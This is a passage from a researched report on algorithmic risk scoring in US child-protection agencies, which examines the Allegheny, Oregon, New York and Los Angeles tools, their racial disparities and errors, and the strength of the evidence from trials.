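The Wisconsin Supreme Court was more permissive in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis argued that a judge had violated due process by considering a COMPAS score at sentencing, because the tool's owner would not disclose how the score weighted its factors. The court upheld the sentence, noting that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the score and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It also ruled that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it required written warnings about the tool's limits, including the secrecy of its calculations.

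Neither ruling settles what a child-protection agency must disclose. The Texas decision came from a trial court, so it does not bind other courts, and the Wisconsin decision applies to sentencing in that state. Parents could argue that a court should demand at least as much openness when a score contributes to a child's removal as when it threatens a job, because keeping a child matters more.

Parents would first have to show that the score contributed to the outcome of their case. Loomis and the Houston teachers knew they had been scored, but a parent may not. Agencies usually use a child-welfare score early in a case, at the hotline or in a file review. The investigation that follows can be frightening and intrusive, but it does not by itself take away custody. By the time a case reaches a judge, the agency normally relies on what its caseworkers saw and what doctors or teachers told them.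 The score that started the investigation may never appear in the court file, and unless the agency has to disclose it, the parent's lawyer will not know to ask about it.

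## Did tools with published designs avoid the same problems?

Oregon's state agency, Allegheny County and New York City each controlled the model their staff used, so no vendor could keep the design from them. Their tools still had many of the problems that critics in Los Angeles and Illinois had blamed on secrecy. For more than two years, Allegheny's tool sometimes showed hotline workers wrong scores. More than half of New York's flags were wrong. Oregon promised to reduce disparities between families when it dropped its tool. None of the three agencies gave parents their scores.

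Openness made the most difference in Allegheny, where outside researchers got the county's records and could compare the tool's results for Black and white children. Nobody has published such a comparison for AURA or Rapid Safety Feedback.

### Oregon's switch to a questionnaire

Oregon modeled its Safety at Screening Tool on Allegheny's and gave it to hotline workers in 2018. The tool showed them a number estimating the risk that a child would enter foster care or face another investigation. Oregon changed Allegheny's design in two ways, according to *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (Ho and Burke, 2022). Oregon used only its own child-welfare records, while Allegheny also used jail, probation and health records, and Oregon added a "fairness correction" to address racial bias.

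A fairness correction usually adjusts scores or cut-offs by group until a chosen error measure is equal across groups. It can't equalize every measure if the groups have different base rates. In the invented example below, the tool has a sensitivity of 70 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Children scored | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Children who later enter foster care | 200 | 100 |
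| Correct flags | 140 | 70 |
| False flags | 80 | 90 |
| Share of the group flagged | 22% | 16% |
| Precision | 64% | 44% |

Parents in group A could object that the tool flags more of their children, and parents in group B that the flags on theirs are wrong more often. If the agency raised the cut-off for group A until the tool flagged only 16 percent, the tool would miss more of the group A children who later enter care. If group A's base rate is higher because its children are in more danger, the stricter cut-off would leave some of them unprotected. But if the rate is higher because the agency is quicker to remove them, the original cut-off repeats the agency's bias.

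Oregon dropped its tool despite the correction. In April 2022 the Associated Press reported that Allegheny's tool had flagged a disproportionate number of Black children. On May 19, Oregon's deputy director told staff by email that hotline workers would stop using the state's tool at the end of June. The email said the decision followed "extensive analysis" and was meant to reduce disparities in the agency's decisions about which families to investigate. Spokesman Jake Sunderland told Ho and Burke that the tool could not work with the state's new screening process, which used Structured Decision Making (SDM), and that officials had long been considering a change. He would not say what disparities had influenced the decision.

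Neither official cited an error rate, and no published error rate seems to have prompted the decision. The timing suggests that the news coverage mattered, especially since Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon had followed it by asking the agency about racial bias. Oregon replaced a model it owned with SDM, a questionnaire whose owner keeps the weights secret. If the state's "extensive analysis" compared the racial gaps under the two tools, the state did not publish the result.

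Oregon owned the code for another model, which was meant to help decide when foster children could go home, but had already paused it because missing records made the data inadequate.

### Whom Allegheny's tool flagged

Allegheny's tool helps workers decide whether to investigate reports of neglect, since the county must investigate reports of abuse whatever their score. The first version combined two models, which estimated a child's chances of entering foster care and of being referred again. Each model scored children from 1 to 20, and workers saw the highest score that either model gave any child in the report. A foster-care score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory" flag, although workers could still close the report with a supervisor's approval. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes this version.

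The county later stopped predicting new referrals and removed data on welfare payments and food stamps, according to the Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022).

Between August 2016 and May 2018, the tool's scores called for a mandatory flag on 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of white children, according to *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and two other universities, also calculated what would have happened if the county had investigated every child the tool rated high risk and no others.

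| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Erin Dalton, who directs the county's human services department, replied that this was a "hypothetical scenario" far removed from how the county used the tool. County officials added that workers could always override it. This is a fair answer to the last row of the table, because Allegheny never let the tool decide alone. It is a weaker answer to the figures on mandatory flags, because the county did use those flags and workers needed a supervisor's permission to override them.

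The hypothetical also somewhat overstates the tool's share of the gap, because the tool alone would have sent investigators to about 59 percent of the Black and white children, while workers sent them to about 47 percent. A stricter cut-off would have lowered the tool's rate to 47 percent. The gap was 11.7 points at the much stricter cut-off for mandatory flags, so at 47 percent it would probably have been between 11.7 and 17.9 points, still well above the workers' gap.

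These results come from the researchers' second analysis. The county had objected to the data used in the first and sent new records, so they ran everything again. The racial gaps hardly changed, but the tool alone went from being 4.5 percentage points more accurate than workers using it to 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was better. Even with the county's cooperation, the answer depended on details such as how the database identified individual children.

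### Two years of wrong scores

Some of the scores that Allegheny's workers saw were wrong. The tool's database queries sometimes returned zero when a family had a relevant record, so the model calculated its score from incomplete information. Most of the displayed scores were still correct or close to it. The county told the Associated Press that the fault lasted more than two years and that it had since fixed the problem.

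The fault let De-Arteaga and colleagues test whether workers followed the tool when it was wrong. They compared the displayed scores with the correct ones, using 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 percent of the rest. They screened in 66 percent of all referrals with a mandatory flag, but 57 percent of those flagged by mistake.

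The workers could make these choices without realizing that the software was broken, because they had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct entries. They had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed. A worker hired later, or one who saw only the score, might do worse.

Overrides also only partly protected families. More than half of the families mistakenly given a mandatory flag were still investigated, compared with about 45 percent of all referrals in the study. Many of these families would have had fairly high scores anyway, so the flag does not explain the whole difference.

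Public control did not prevent the fault, and workers could not see on their screens the inputs that might have exposed it. But the county disclosed the problem and let researchers study it.

### Choices inside an open design

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that does statistical work on human rights, audited the tool with data and documents from the county. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, published in 2023, treats the tool's technical design choices as policy decisions. One of its main objections is to predictors that never expire. The auditors wrote that these had the effect of "casting permanent suspicion" on families and left them no recourse. HRDAG (2023) warned that the tool could flag parents with disabilities forever.

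Allegheny County's tool has drawn on mental-health and substance-abuse records, so it raised the same worry about recovered parents as AURA had. Its auditors could examine how it worked, whereas AURA's critics had to guess. The county removed data on welfare payments and food stamps, but publishing the design did not settle which facts about a parent an agency should be allowed to use.

Showing workers the highest score of any child in the household also makes larger families more likely to get a high score. If each child independently had a 10 percent chance of a high score, a family with three children would have a 27 percent chance of getting one. The real effect is smaller because siblings share their parents' records. Scores of 18 to 20 were defined as the top 15 percent of the children used to build the model, but Stapleton and colleagues counted 26.4 percent of children under a mandatory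 flag. Taking the highest score in each household probably explains part of that gap. It also affects racial groups differently, since referrals involving Black children in Allegheny tend to involve more children.

The published design has not helped parents contest their own scores, because neither they nor their lawyers may see them. Robin Frank, a lawyer who represents parents in Pittsburgh, told the Associated Press that a judge once demanded a family's score and the county resisted. Dalton worried that giving parents their scores could discourage them from seeking services. That is a risk if using a service can raise the score, but it is also a reason to reconsider including service use in the model. Douglas County, Colorado, which uses a similar tool, said it would give scores to families who asked.

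### Did the racial gap widen or narrow?

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) is the most detailed study of the tool's effect on racial disparities. It covers 79,725 neglect referrals from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, workers were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one involving only white children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points.

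For removals, the researchers used abuse reports as a comparison group. The county investigates all of them, so the tool could not affect that decision. If the racial gap in removals narrowed after neglect reports but not after abuse reports, the tool was a likelier cause than some countywide change. On this test, the tool cut the gap in removals within three months by an estimated 1.7 points, or 48 percent. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a reduction of about 3.5 points to an increase of 0.1.

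*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) compared the period before the tool with one that began in October 2019, when the county was using a later version. Among children whose neglect reports led to an investigation, removals within 180 days fell from 7.3 to 5.9 percent for white children and from 8.7 to 5.0 percent for Black children. The racial gap was no longer statistically significant.

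Something besides the tool was evidently reducing removals across the county. Removals after neglect investigations fell by 33.4 percent overall, but removals after abuse investigations, where the tool played no part in the screening decision, fell by 33.3 percent. The later period also included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and several changes in county policy, and Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince caution that they could not fully separate the effects of these from those of the tool.

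The county's own summary, *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, gives larger effects. The table compares the main estimates. A positive gap means a higher rate for Black children.

| Source | What it measures | Gap before, in points | Gap with the tool, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stapleton and colleagues | Children investigated after a neglect report | 7.8 | 7.1 |
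| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Neglect referrals investigated | 10.9 | About 7.6 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Neglect referrals followed by a removal within three months | 3.5 | About 1.8 |
| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince | Children removed within 180 days of a neglect investigation | 1.4 | −0.9 |
| Allegheny County | Investigated referrals followed by a removal | 4.3 | 1.2 |

None of these estimates shows a wider gap after the county adopted the tool, but the size of any reduction is much less certain. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool, still work with the county and disclose interests in a data consulting company. In 2022 the county gave the Associated Press an unpublished analysis by the developers that found no statistically significant effect on the gap in investigations. In the 2026 paper's year-by-year estimates, that gap shrank sharply when the county adopted the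 tool and then widened again, except among the highest-scoring referrals, where the improvement lasted.

A tool with a wider racial gap than the workers could still narrow the workers' gap because they had been treating families with similar scores differently. Among the highest-scoring referrals, workers had investigated those involving Black children at a rate 9.2 percentage points higher than those involving white children. The tool's default was to investigate both, which cut the difference by 6 points. But if every decision had followed the tool, the overall gap would have grown, because Black children were more likely to have high scores. Both results can be true because Stapleton and colleagues compared the tool with workers who used it, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared workers before and after they had it.

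The gap can narrow without fewer investigations of Black families. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted referrals that workers screened out but that were followed by a removal within six months. These fell from 1.50 to 1.17 percent of referrals involving white children, and from 3.02 to 2.70 percent of those involving Black children. The larger drop for white children suggests that the tool led workers to investigate high-risk white families they would previously have missed. That may have made those children safer, but it would not satisfy a critic who thinks the county investigates too many families of every race.

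The county offers assurance that workers can override the tool, but that freedom also has a drawback. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analyzed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored middling scores, paid attention to very high and very low ones, and seldom changed a decision to match a score. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's history and didn't account for context. Workers who seldom follow the scores will resist some bad ones but also benefit less from good ones. In Allegheny, most of the measured effect came from high scores, for which the county had made investigation the default.

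### New York's in-house model

New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) built its own model and launched it in 2018. The model scores the risk of severe harm to a child in families already under investigation, and senior specialists then review 200 to 300 of the cases a month. Illinois was supposed to use Rapid Safety Feedback in much the same way. The Markup made most of the ACS design public in *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025), after its reporters obtained an internal technical audit under a public-records law.

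The agency's analysts trained the model on cases from 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm. It uses 279 variables, including the family's neighborhood, the mother's age, the number of siblings, the caretaker's mental health, and the number and length of calls about the child. The auditors acknowledged that its predictions about hundreds of cases "are more likely to be incorrect than correct" because severe harm is so rare. This base-rate problem was also one reason AURA was dropped, although the agency's model had no vendor and no trade secrets.

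The auditors also found that the model picked out past cases of harm better than the agency's earlier rules, such as choosing families with a child under one or a caretaker who abused drugs or alcohol. The best argument for the model is that if ACS has time to review only 300 cases a month, a list that is mostly wrong can still be the best one available. That argument depends on a wrong flag doing a family little harm, but in New York the specialist who reviews a flagged case may tell investigators to interview relatives, call teachers or consult the agency's lawyers.

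ACS has not studied whether these reviews change what happens to families or lead to more removals. Its spokeswoman, Marisa Kaufman, told The Markup that an experiment to test this was not feasible. A randomized trial might be hard to justify, but the agency could learn a good deal from its existing records by comparing families just above the cut-off, who get the extra review, with families just below it, who have nearly the same risk but don't get the review. Rittenhouse is already working on such a study at Allegheny's high-risk threshold.

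The other main dispute is about race. The model does not use race directly, but the auditors said that variables such as geography could partly stand in for it. Black families are reported to ACS at seven times the rate of white families, and every report adds to the data. Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026) quotes the auditors as finding "substantial variation across race/ethnic groups", which they attributed partly to real differences between the groups and partly to bias. Kaufman said ACS checks whether the model performs similarly for each racial group and mixes current with past data to avoid relying on historical patterns. Critics reply that some inputs, such as a family's "financial resource management", penalize poverty regardless of what those checks find.

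ACS discloses little about how it uses its models. It does not tell families, their lawyers or its own caseworkers when the model flags a case. City law requires yearly reports on such tools. ACS had six by the time Defector examined the reports, which did not explain in detail what data the algorithms were trained on or how caseworkers used them.

### When the target is the agency's own decision

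Allegheny's model predicts removals, which depend on decisions by callers, hotline workers, caseworkers and courts. Bias in any of these decisions becomes part of the outcome the model learns to predict.

Suppose two neighborhoods each have 100 children in serious danger, and the agency removes 60 of them from the first and 40 from the second. A model that predicted removals perfectly would rate children in the first neighborhood as 50 percent riskier, although the danger is the same. The model would still pass an accuracy test against later removals, because the test uses the same biased outcome.

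Evidence suggests that removals depend on race. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research from Michigan in which a call about a Black child was 55 percent more likely to end in foster care than a call about a white child with the same potential for future maltreatment. If race affected Allegheny's past decisions in a similar way, leaving race out of the model would not remove that effect, because other records can stand in for race.

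Even without bias, removal is an awkward target for a hotline, because the worker needs to know what will happen to the child if nobody investigates. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a paper on how language models handle such predictions, defines the hotline's target as the risk of another referral if the worker screens the child out. Allegheny's model instead estimates the risk of removal if the worker screens the child in. For example, a mother might leave a toddler alone during night shifts because she has no childcare. If an investigator would find her childcare, the chance of removal is low, and so is the score. But the child will stay in danger if the worker closes the report, so an investigation would do the family a lot of good.

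Defenders of predicting removal argue that courts order it only when a child faces serious danger, so it is a reasonable stand-in for severe maltreatment. Allegheny County goes further on its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, where it describes the tool as in current use and the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The model actually estimates the likelihood of removal, which differs from harm because some harmed children never enter foster care and the agency may remove others without good reason. The county's wording is less alarming than the percentages in Illinois, but it also misdescribes what a score measures.

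Rittenhouse and colleagues concede that agencies sometimes remove children wrongly, but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often this happens, so comparing removals before and after its launch is still informative. Investigators in Allegheny don't see the score, which supports this argument. The argument fails if removal practice changed for other reasons, as it evidently had by the period that Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince studied. However, the 2026 paper covers mostly earlier years and has a comparison group to allow for such changes. The argument also supports only the evaluation, not the scores, because a steady bias in removals would cancel out of a before-and-after comparison but still be built into every family's score.

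An agency could avoid the problem by predicting something it doesn't decide, such as hospital treatment for injuries, or the deaths and severe injuries that AURA predicted. New York's model is meant to do the same but may not fully succeed, because Samant and colleagues described its target as substantiated physical or sexual abuse, and substantiation is the agency's own finding. Agencies therefore face a trade-off, because the outcomes they don't decide are rarer, and predicting them produces mostly false alarms.

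Another option is to train the model on removals but judge it by an independent outcome. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly gave workers at a child-protection agency elsewhere access to an algorithm's scores. Access reduced the number of children who went to the hospital with injuries, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues' summary of the trial. It also reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. Because access was random and the agency does not decide who gets hurt, this is better evidence that a risk score can protect children than any count of removals. But Black children made up only 4 percent of those involved with that agency, so the trial can't establish how such a tool affects racial disparities in a place like Allegheny, where half of all neglect referrals involve a Black child.

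## Why are agencies adopting risk models again, and how good is the evidence?

Los Angeles County confirmed in 2017 that it had dropped AURA, but by April 2026 it was using a different predictive risk model in 18 offices. The federal government now encourages other agencies to adopt such models, and Idaho planned to expand one statewide in March 2026.

The evidence is better than when SAS and Eckerd were offering their tools, because economists have since run randomized trials in which only some workers saw the scores. But supporters also cite a 23 percent fall in deaths and near-deaths in Los Angeles, a figure from a weaker comparison that the model's developers helped make.

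### From a state project to a county model

The "glass box" model that Nash preferred to AURA began in 2016 as a state research project. California has no database linking records across its agencies, so the researchers wanted to know whether a model built only from child-protection records could be nearly as accurate as Allegheny's. The Centre for Social Data Analytics, a partner in the project, later wrote that the state was working with counties on plans to use the model.

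The state never did. Its Department of Social Services advised against using a model at any specific decision point, and worries about racial equity contributed to its retreat. But the department suggested a model might help in other ways, such as finding families who would benefit from services or assigning staff.

Los Angeles County's child-protection agency, DCFS, followed that advice. Its Risk Stratification Model runs after the hotline has opened an investigation and before anyone decides whether to open a case. Many of the same researchers built the model, led by Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, who had also built Allegheny's tool. Jennie Feria, who had led AURA, was one of the DCFS executives on the project.

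The county had practical reasons to try a risk model again. A 2019 state audit found that its workers were not completing safety and risk assessments on time or accurately. A supervisor said in 2020 that DCFS had hired 3,000 workers in four years and that its supervisors were very young too. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2022) presents the tool as a way to show supervisors which investigations need the most attention. Unlike AURA, the algorithm belongs to the county, and the researchers published a full list of its inputs.

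DCFS launched the model in three offices in August 2021: Belvedere, Lancaster and Santa Fe Springs. It added three offices in June 2025 and 12 more between February and April 2026. The last office, West Los Angeles, was due to start in late summer, according to Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues (2026), in *Methodology Addendum*.

### What the model predicts and how

The model estimates the chance that a child will enter foster care within 24 months of a referral. It uses 292 inputs from the county's own child-welfare records. More than a third of the inputs describe earlier allegations, and others cover the current referral, the ages of the people involved, and earlier cases and placements. The researchers left out race and geography. The model cannot use a family's history in other counties, because the county's database does not include it.

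The method is called LASSO regression. An ordinary regression of this type gives each input a weight, adds up the weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. With 292 inputs, it may pick up patterns that occur only by chance in the records used to build it. LASSO reduces this risk by choosing the weights that minimize:

prediction error + λ × (sum of the sizes of the weights, ignoring plus or minus signs)

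The number λ sets how heavily the method penalizes large weights. An input keeps a nonzero weight only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty, so many weights shrink to zero. The researchers tried 100 values of λ. They also compared the result with a statewide random forest, a more complex model that combines many decision trees. The random forest did only slightly better, with an AUC of 0.84 against 0.83.

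LASSO is easier to inspect than a random forest, but its weights can still be hard to interpret. A family with many earlier referrals usually has many earlier allegations too, and LASSO may give nearly all the weight to one of these inputs and none to the other. Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues therefore warn that a single weight does not show how much that input contributes to a child's risk.

Community members preferred that the model predict foster care placement because lawyers and a court are involved in that decision, whereas a caseworker largely decides whether to substantiate an allegation. The agency still helps decide on placement, as it does in Allegheny.

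### How accurate is it?

The researchers tested the model on 69,403 records that they had not used to build it. Each record paired one child with one investigated referral, and in 13.8 percent of them the child entered foster care within 24 months. In the tenth of records with the highest scores, 56.9 percent of the children entered care (the model's precision at that cut-off). That tenth included 40.8 percent of all placements (its sensitivity). Because 13.8 percent of the records ended in placement, even a perfect model that flagged only a tenth of them would have identified at most about 72 percent of placements.

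About a third of the children who entered care did so because of the investigation the model had just scored, which left little time for a warning to prevent their removal.

The 2026 addendum wrongly says that the AUC of 0.830 means the model "correctly classified outcomes in 83% of test cases." The AUC measures how often the model ranks a child who entered care above one who did not. The share of cases classified correctly depends on the cut-off. When the highest-scoring tenth is flagged, the published figures imply that this share was about 88 percent, compared with 86 percent for a tool that never flagged anyone.

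The new model's precision is 56.9 percent, compared with AURA's 4.3 percent, but nearly all of the apparent improvement could come from choosing a more common outcome. Foster-care placement is roughly 25 times as common as the severe events that AURA predicted. If the new model kept its sensitivity and its false positive rate of about 5 percent, but its target became as rare as AURA's, its precision would fall to about 4.5 percent. This comparison is rough because it relies on an estimate of how many referrals SAS scored.

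The table shows how the model performed for the three largest racial and ethnic groups. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Group | Entered care within 24 months | Precision | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black children | 19.7% | 58.0% | 48.4% | 8.6% |
| Hispanic children | 13.3% | 56.2% | 37.2% | 4.4% |
| White children | 12.9% | 53.3% | 41.8% | 5.4% |

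The developers considered the model well calibrated across these groups because a flag was about equally likely to be right in each. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University repeated the racial analysis and got consistent results. But among children who did not enter care, the model flagged Black children about 1.6 times as often as white children. Whether that is unfair depends largely on what a flag leads to, since a family might welcome extra help but not extra scrutiny.

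The developers also checked whether a model trained on removals could identify children at risk of being killed. They looked at 19 children who died by homicide between 2016 and 2020 after DCFS had investigated a report about them. The model would have flagged 10 of the 19 (53 percent) at least once before they died, compared with 9.9 percent of the children who did not die. This suggests that the scores reflect real danger as well as the agency's habits. But with so few deaths, the true share flagged could plausibly be as low as about 29 percent or as high as about 76 percent.

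### Extra supervision and second reviews

DCFS labels an investigation for "Enhanced Support" if its model scores the case in the top tenth and the case involves a child aged 10 or younger. Staff see the label instead of a number, so they can't mistake a score for a probability of death, as happened in Illinois. The supervisor may then review the family's full history with the caseworker before the first visit, consult a senior manager early, or bring in a community organization. DCFS suggests these steps but does not require a particular one. The model runs overnight, so the label arrives the next morning, when a worker may already have responded to an urgent report.

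In July 2025, DCFS began using low scores to reconsider whether some investigations are needed, a process it calls "Enhanced Referral Review". It started in the Palmdale, Santa Clarita and Torrance offices. An investigation qualifies if it scores in the bottom half and the hotline has allowed five days for a response. It must not involve allegations of physical abuse, sexual abuse or severe neglect, and the family's history with the agency must fall within certain limits. Staff read the hotline worker's notes and may call the person who made the report. They then decide whether to investigate, close the referral, or close it and connect the family with services.

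Over five months, 378 of the three offices' 2,005 investigations (19 percent) qualified. At the same rate, about 5,700 of the roughly 30,000 referrals that DCFS screened in during 2025 would have qualified. This use partly answers critics who see risk models only as a way to investigate more families.

A family may score low only because the agency knows little about it. Staff in all three offices said the model sometimes selected neglect referrals whose notes described circumstances that required an investigation, usually because the family had little recorded history. In an earlier review, DCFS staff examined 40 low-scoring referrals involving Black children that had led to investigations but no substantiated allegations. They concluded that the hotline had been right to send someone, since many of the families needed follow-up or services. DCFS was judging its own decisions, but the finding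 does not support closing referrals based on a low score alone.

The addendum doesn't report what happened to families after staff closed their referrals. DCFS planned three months of monitoring starting in May 2026, including a check on whether the same children were reported again.

### Did deaths and near-deaths fall by 23 percent?

Los Angeles County DCFS's press release *New Analysis of DCFS Data Shows Improvement in Safety* (2024) announced that the three-office pilot had brought "significant improvements in child safety" and that the county would adopt the tool permanently. It gave no figures for the improvement. The 2026 addendum reports that the rate of deaths and near-deaths after investigations marked for Enhanced Support was 23 percent lower in the pilot offices than in other offices, a difference it describes as statistically significant.

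The model can score investigations in every office, including those where supervisors did not yet see the scores. The analysts could therefore compare investigations with similarly high scores in pilot and non-pilot offices, which is much fairer than comparing all the families in one office with all those in another. They also found early signs that workers in the pilot offices had more contact with high-scoring families, which is how the program was supposed to help.

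But DCFS chose the pilot offices based on geography, the other pilot projects under way and other factors, not at random. With only three offices, a good manager or a strong local clinic could account for part of the difference. The addendum doesn't show whether the pilot offices already had lower rates before August 2021, and it omits the number of deaths and near-deaths, the length of the follow-up and the margin of error.

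By a rough calculation, a 23 percent difference would pass the usual test of statistical significance only if there were at least about 65 deaths and near-deaths in the pilot offices and 450 in the others. This assumes that the county's 19 offices had equal numbers of high-scoring investigations and that the deaths and near-deaths were independent of one another. DCFS opened about 42,000 investigations in 2023. At that rate, about 10,000 would have scored in the top tenth during the 29 months analyzed, and about one in 20 of those would have had to precede a death or near-death for the difference to be significant.

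That seems too many. The developers had earlier found these events to be two to five times as common after high-scoring investigations as after others. Even if they were five times as common, there would have been about 900 more events among the other investigations, for a total of about 1,400 in 29 months. SAS counted only about 225 severe events a year among the referrals it scored, and that included severe injuries. The analysts may have followed families for longer than SAS did, or counted the same child once for every investigation. Repeated counting would make the result look more certain than it was. Publishing the counts would show what explains the difference.

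The analysis was not independent either, because DCFS carried it out with the Children's Data Network, which had led the model's development and which Putnam-Hornstein co-directs. Mathematica, an outside research organization, was involved from the start, but its job was to gather data from staff in the pilot offices, according to Los Angeles County DCFS's *Risk Stratification One Year Update* (2022).

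FREOPP (2026), a think tank that supports predictive models, has already repeated the figure without its qualifications. It wrote that the use of these models in Los Angeles County "has been associated with a 23 percent reduction in child near fatalities and fatalities". The comparison covered only high-scoring investigations, and only three offices had the program, but readers would assume that the figure applied to the whole county. The drop might be real, but the published evidence is too weak to show that the model caused it.

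### What happened when chance decided who saw the scores

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports on a randomized trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, that covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors saw a risk score alongside the usual case records for some children but not for others. Chance decided which cases got a score, so other differences between the groups should roughly balance out.

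The scores led to more foster-care placements and more services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the rest. They also reduced later maltreatment referrals. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the scores widened racial disparities, but the trial may have been too small to detect a modest change.

The drop in later referrals may mean that children were safer, but the extra placements could have caused some of it. Teachers and neighbors are less likely to report parents again while their child is in foster care, because the child no longer lives with them. Suppose each group had 100 high-risk children, and half of those who stayed home would be reported again. If showing workers the scores raised placements from 20 to 30, re-reports would fall from 40 to 35 even though no home had become safer. Additional services may also have made children safer, but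 re-reports alone can't separate that effect from the effect of placements.

The trial also bears on agencies' frequent promise that a risk model will only support human judgment. Baron told StateScoop that the tool was "purely meant to complement" human expertise and did not direct anyone to remove a child. Supervisors kept the final say, yet removals rose among the children with the highest scores. Some of those children may have needed to leave home. But because the model predicts removal, showing its scores can help make its predictions come true. An agency that later checked the scores against removals would then overestimate the tool's accuracy.

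Hospital records avoid much of this problem. *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills's trial of 4,681 cases, found that hospital admissions for injuries were 21 percent lower among children whose workers could see the scores. The agency investigated about the same share of families in both groups, so the gain came from choosing different families to investigate, though workers did not simply investigate more of the high scorers. Simulations suggested that following the algorithm automatically would have produced worse results.

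This remains the strongest evidence for risk scores, but the size of the effect is uncertain. A January 2025 version of *Better Together?* estimated the fall in injuries at 29 percent. Grimon and Mills registered the experiment in advance and did not build the tool, but their study belongs to a research program led by Vaithianathan, whose center developed the algorithm, and Putnam-Hornstein.

### Do workers use the scores?

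In the Grimon and Mills trial, workers opened the tool in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could. In the transcript study by Wildeman and three co-authors in Douglas County, Colorado, caseworkers rarely acted on the scores. The transcripts covered 207 referrals in 41 meetings. Randomly selected teams could see a score, and they looked at it only after an initial discussion.

High scores changed only two decisions. In one, caseworkers had planned to screen out a report of physical abuse because important information was missing, but a score of 16 out of 20 made them reconsider whether a child's cuts might be more than scratches. In the other, a score of 20 led them to alert colleagues who were already investigating the family. Some caseworkers made a game of guessing the score before they opened it.

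The display did not help much. It showed the percentage of children at each score who later entered foster care, which was only 35% for the top score of 20. Caseworkers discussed the score and ignored the percentage. One called a 12 "a very neutral number for me." Some also assumed that a parent's criminal record, which the model did not use, would raise the score. These recordings date from soon after the launch, when staff had received three hours of training, so workers with more experience might use the scores differently.

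Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, looked for effects in a large western county over a longer period. Because of a technical problem, teams meeting in the morning could see the scores but afternoon teams could not. They conclude that the tool led workers to investigate fewer low-risk referrals and to send more of them to a less formal track. They found no such effect on high-risk referrals, and the effects they did find faded over time.

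These results are hard to trust because the study mainly compares morning and afternoon teams after the launch, and those teams differed in other ways. Morning teams screened in 48 percent of referrals and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the two groups of referrals had the same average risk score. The study's abstract describes a difference-in-differences method, which would compare the gap between the teams before the launch with the gap afterward, but according to its limitations section, unreliable timestamps made this impossible.

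Some of the outcomes also conflict. In one analysis, fewer children were reported again within two years when workers used the tool. In another, 56 percent of children were reported again when workers used it, compared with 51 percent when they did not. Workers chose when to open the tool and may have done so for the more worrying cases, so neither comparison shows what effect the scores had.

Evidence from many counties is also mixed. In *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, Eiermann (2024) analyzed more than a million maltreatment investigations. According to Haim and Vaithianathan, the study covered 121 counties and found no clear reduction in later maltreatment assessments. Racial gaps narrowed, but agencies may have intervened more often in poor families.

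These differences make sense if the effect of a score depends on how an agency uses it. Northampton gave scores to supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny, while Douglas County gave them to teams that had already discussed the case and reached a decision. An agency that buys a similar model can't assume it will get the same results.

### The federal push

In November 2025, President Donald Trump issued an executive order on foster care. It urged states to prevent removals through services such as parenting classes and counseling, and to adopt technology such as predictive analytics. The next month, the federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF) brought together 21 state and local agencies to discuss risk models. StateScoop reported that only four of the states represented had counties using them. It counted Oregon among the four, although Oregon's state agency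 had stopped using its hotline tool in 2022.

ACF's *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*, an issue brief published in March 2026, argues for adopting predictive models because they use records that an agency already has, while questionnaires take time to complete and depend on workers' answers. Experience in Los Angeles seems to support this criticism of questionnaires, since caseworkers there often filled them in after making a decision.

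But ACF also says the older tools have "minimal predictive accuracy." California's results for SDM don't support that, since agencies removed children from very-high-risk families about nine times as often as from low-risk ones. A new model may still be more accurate, but an agency should compare it with the older tool on its own cases.

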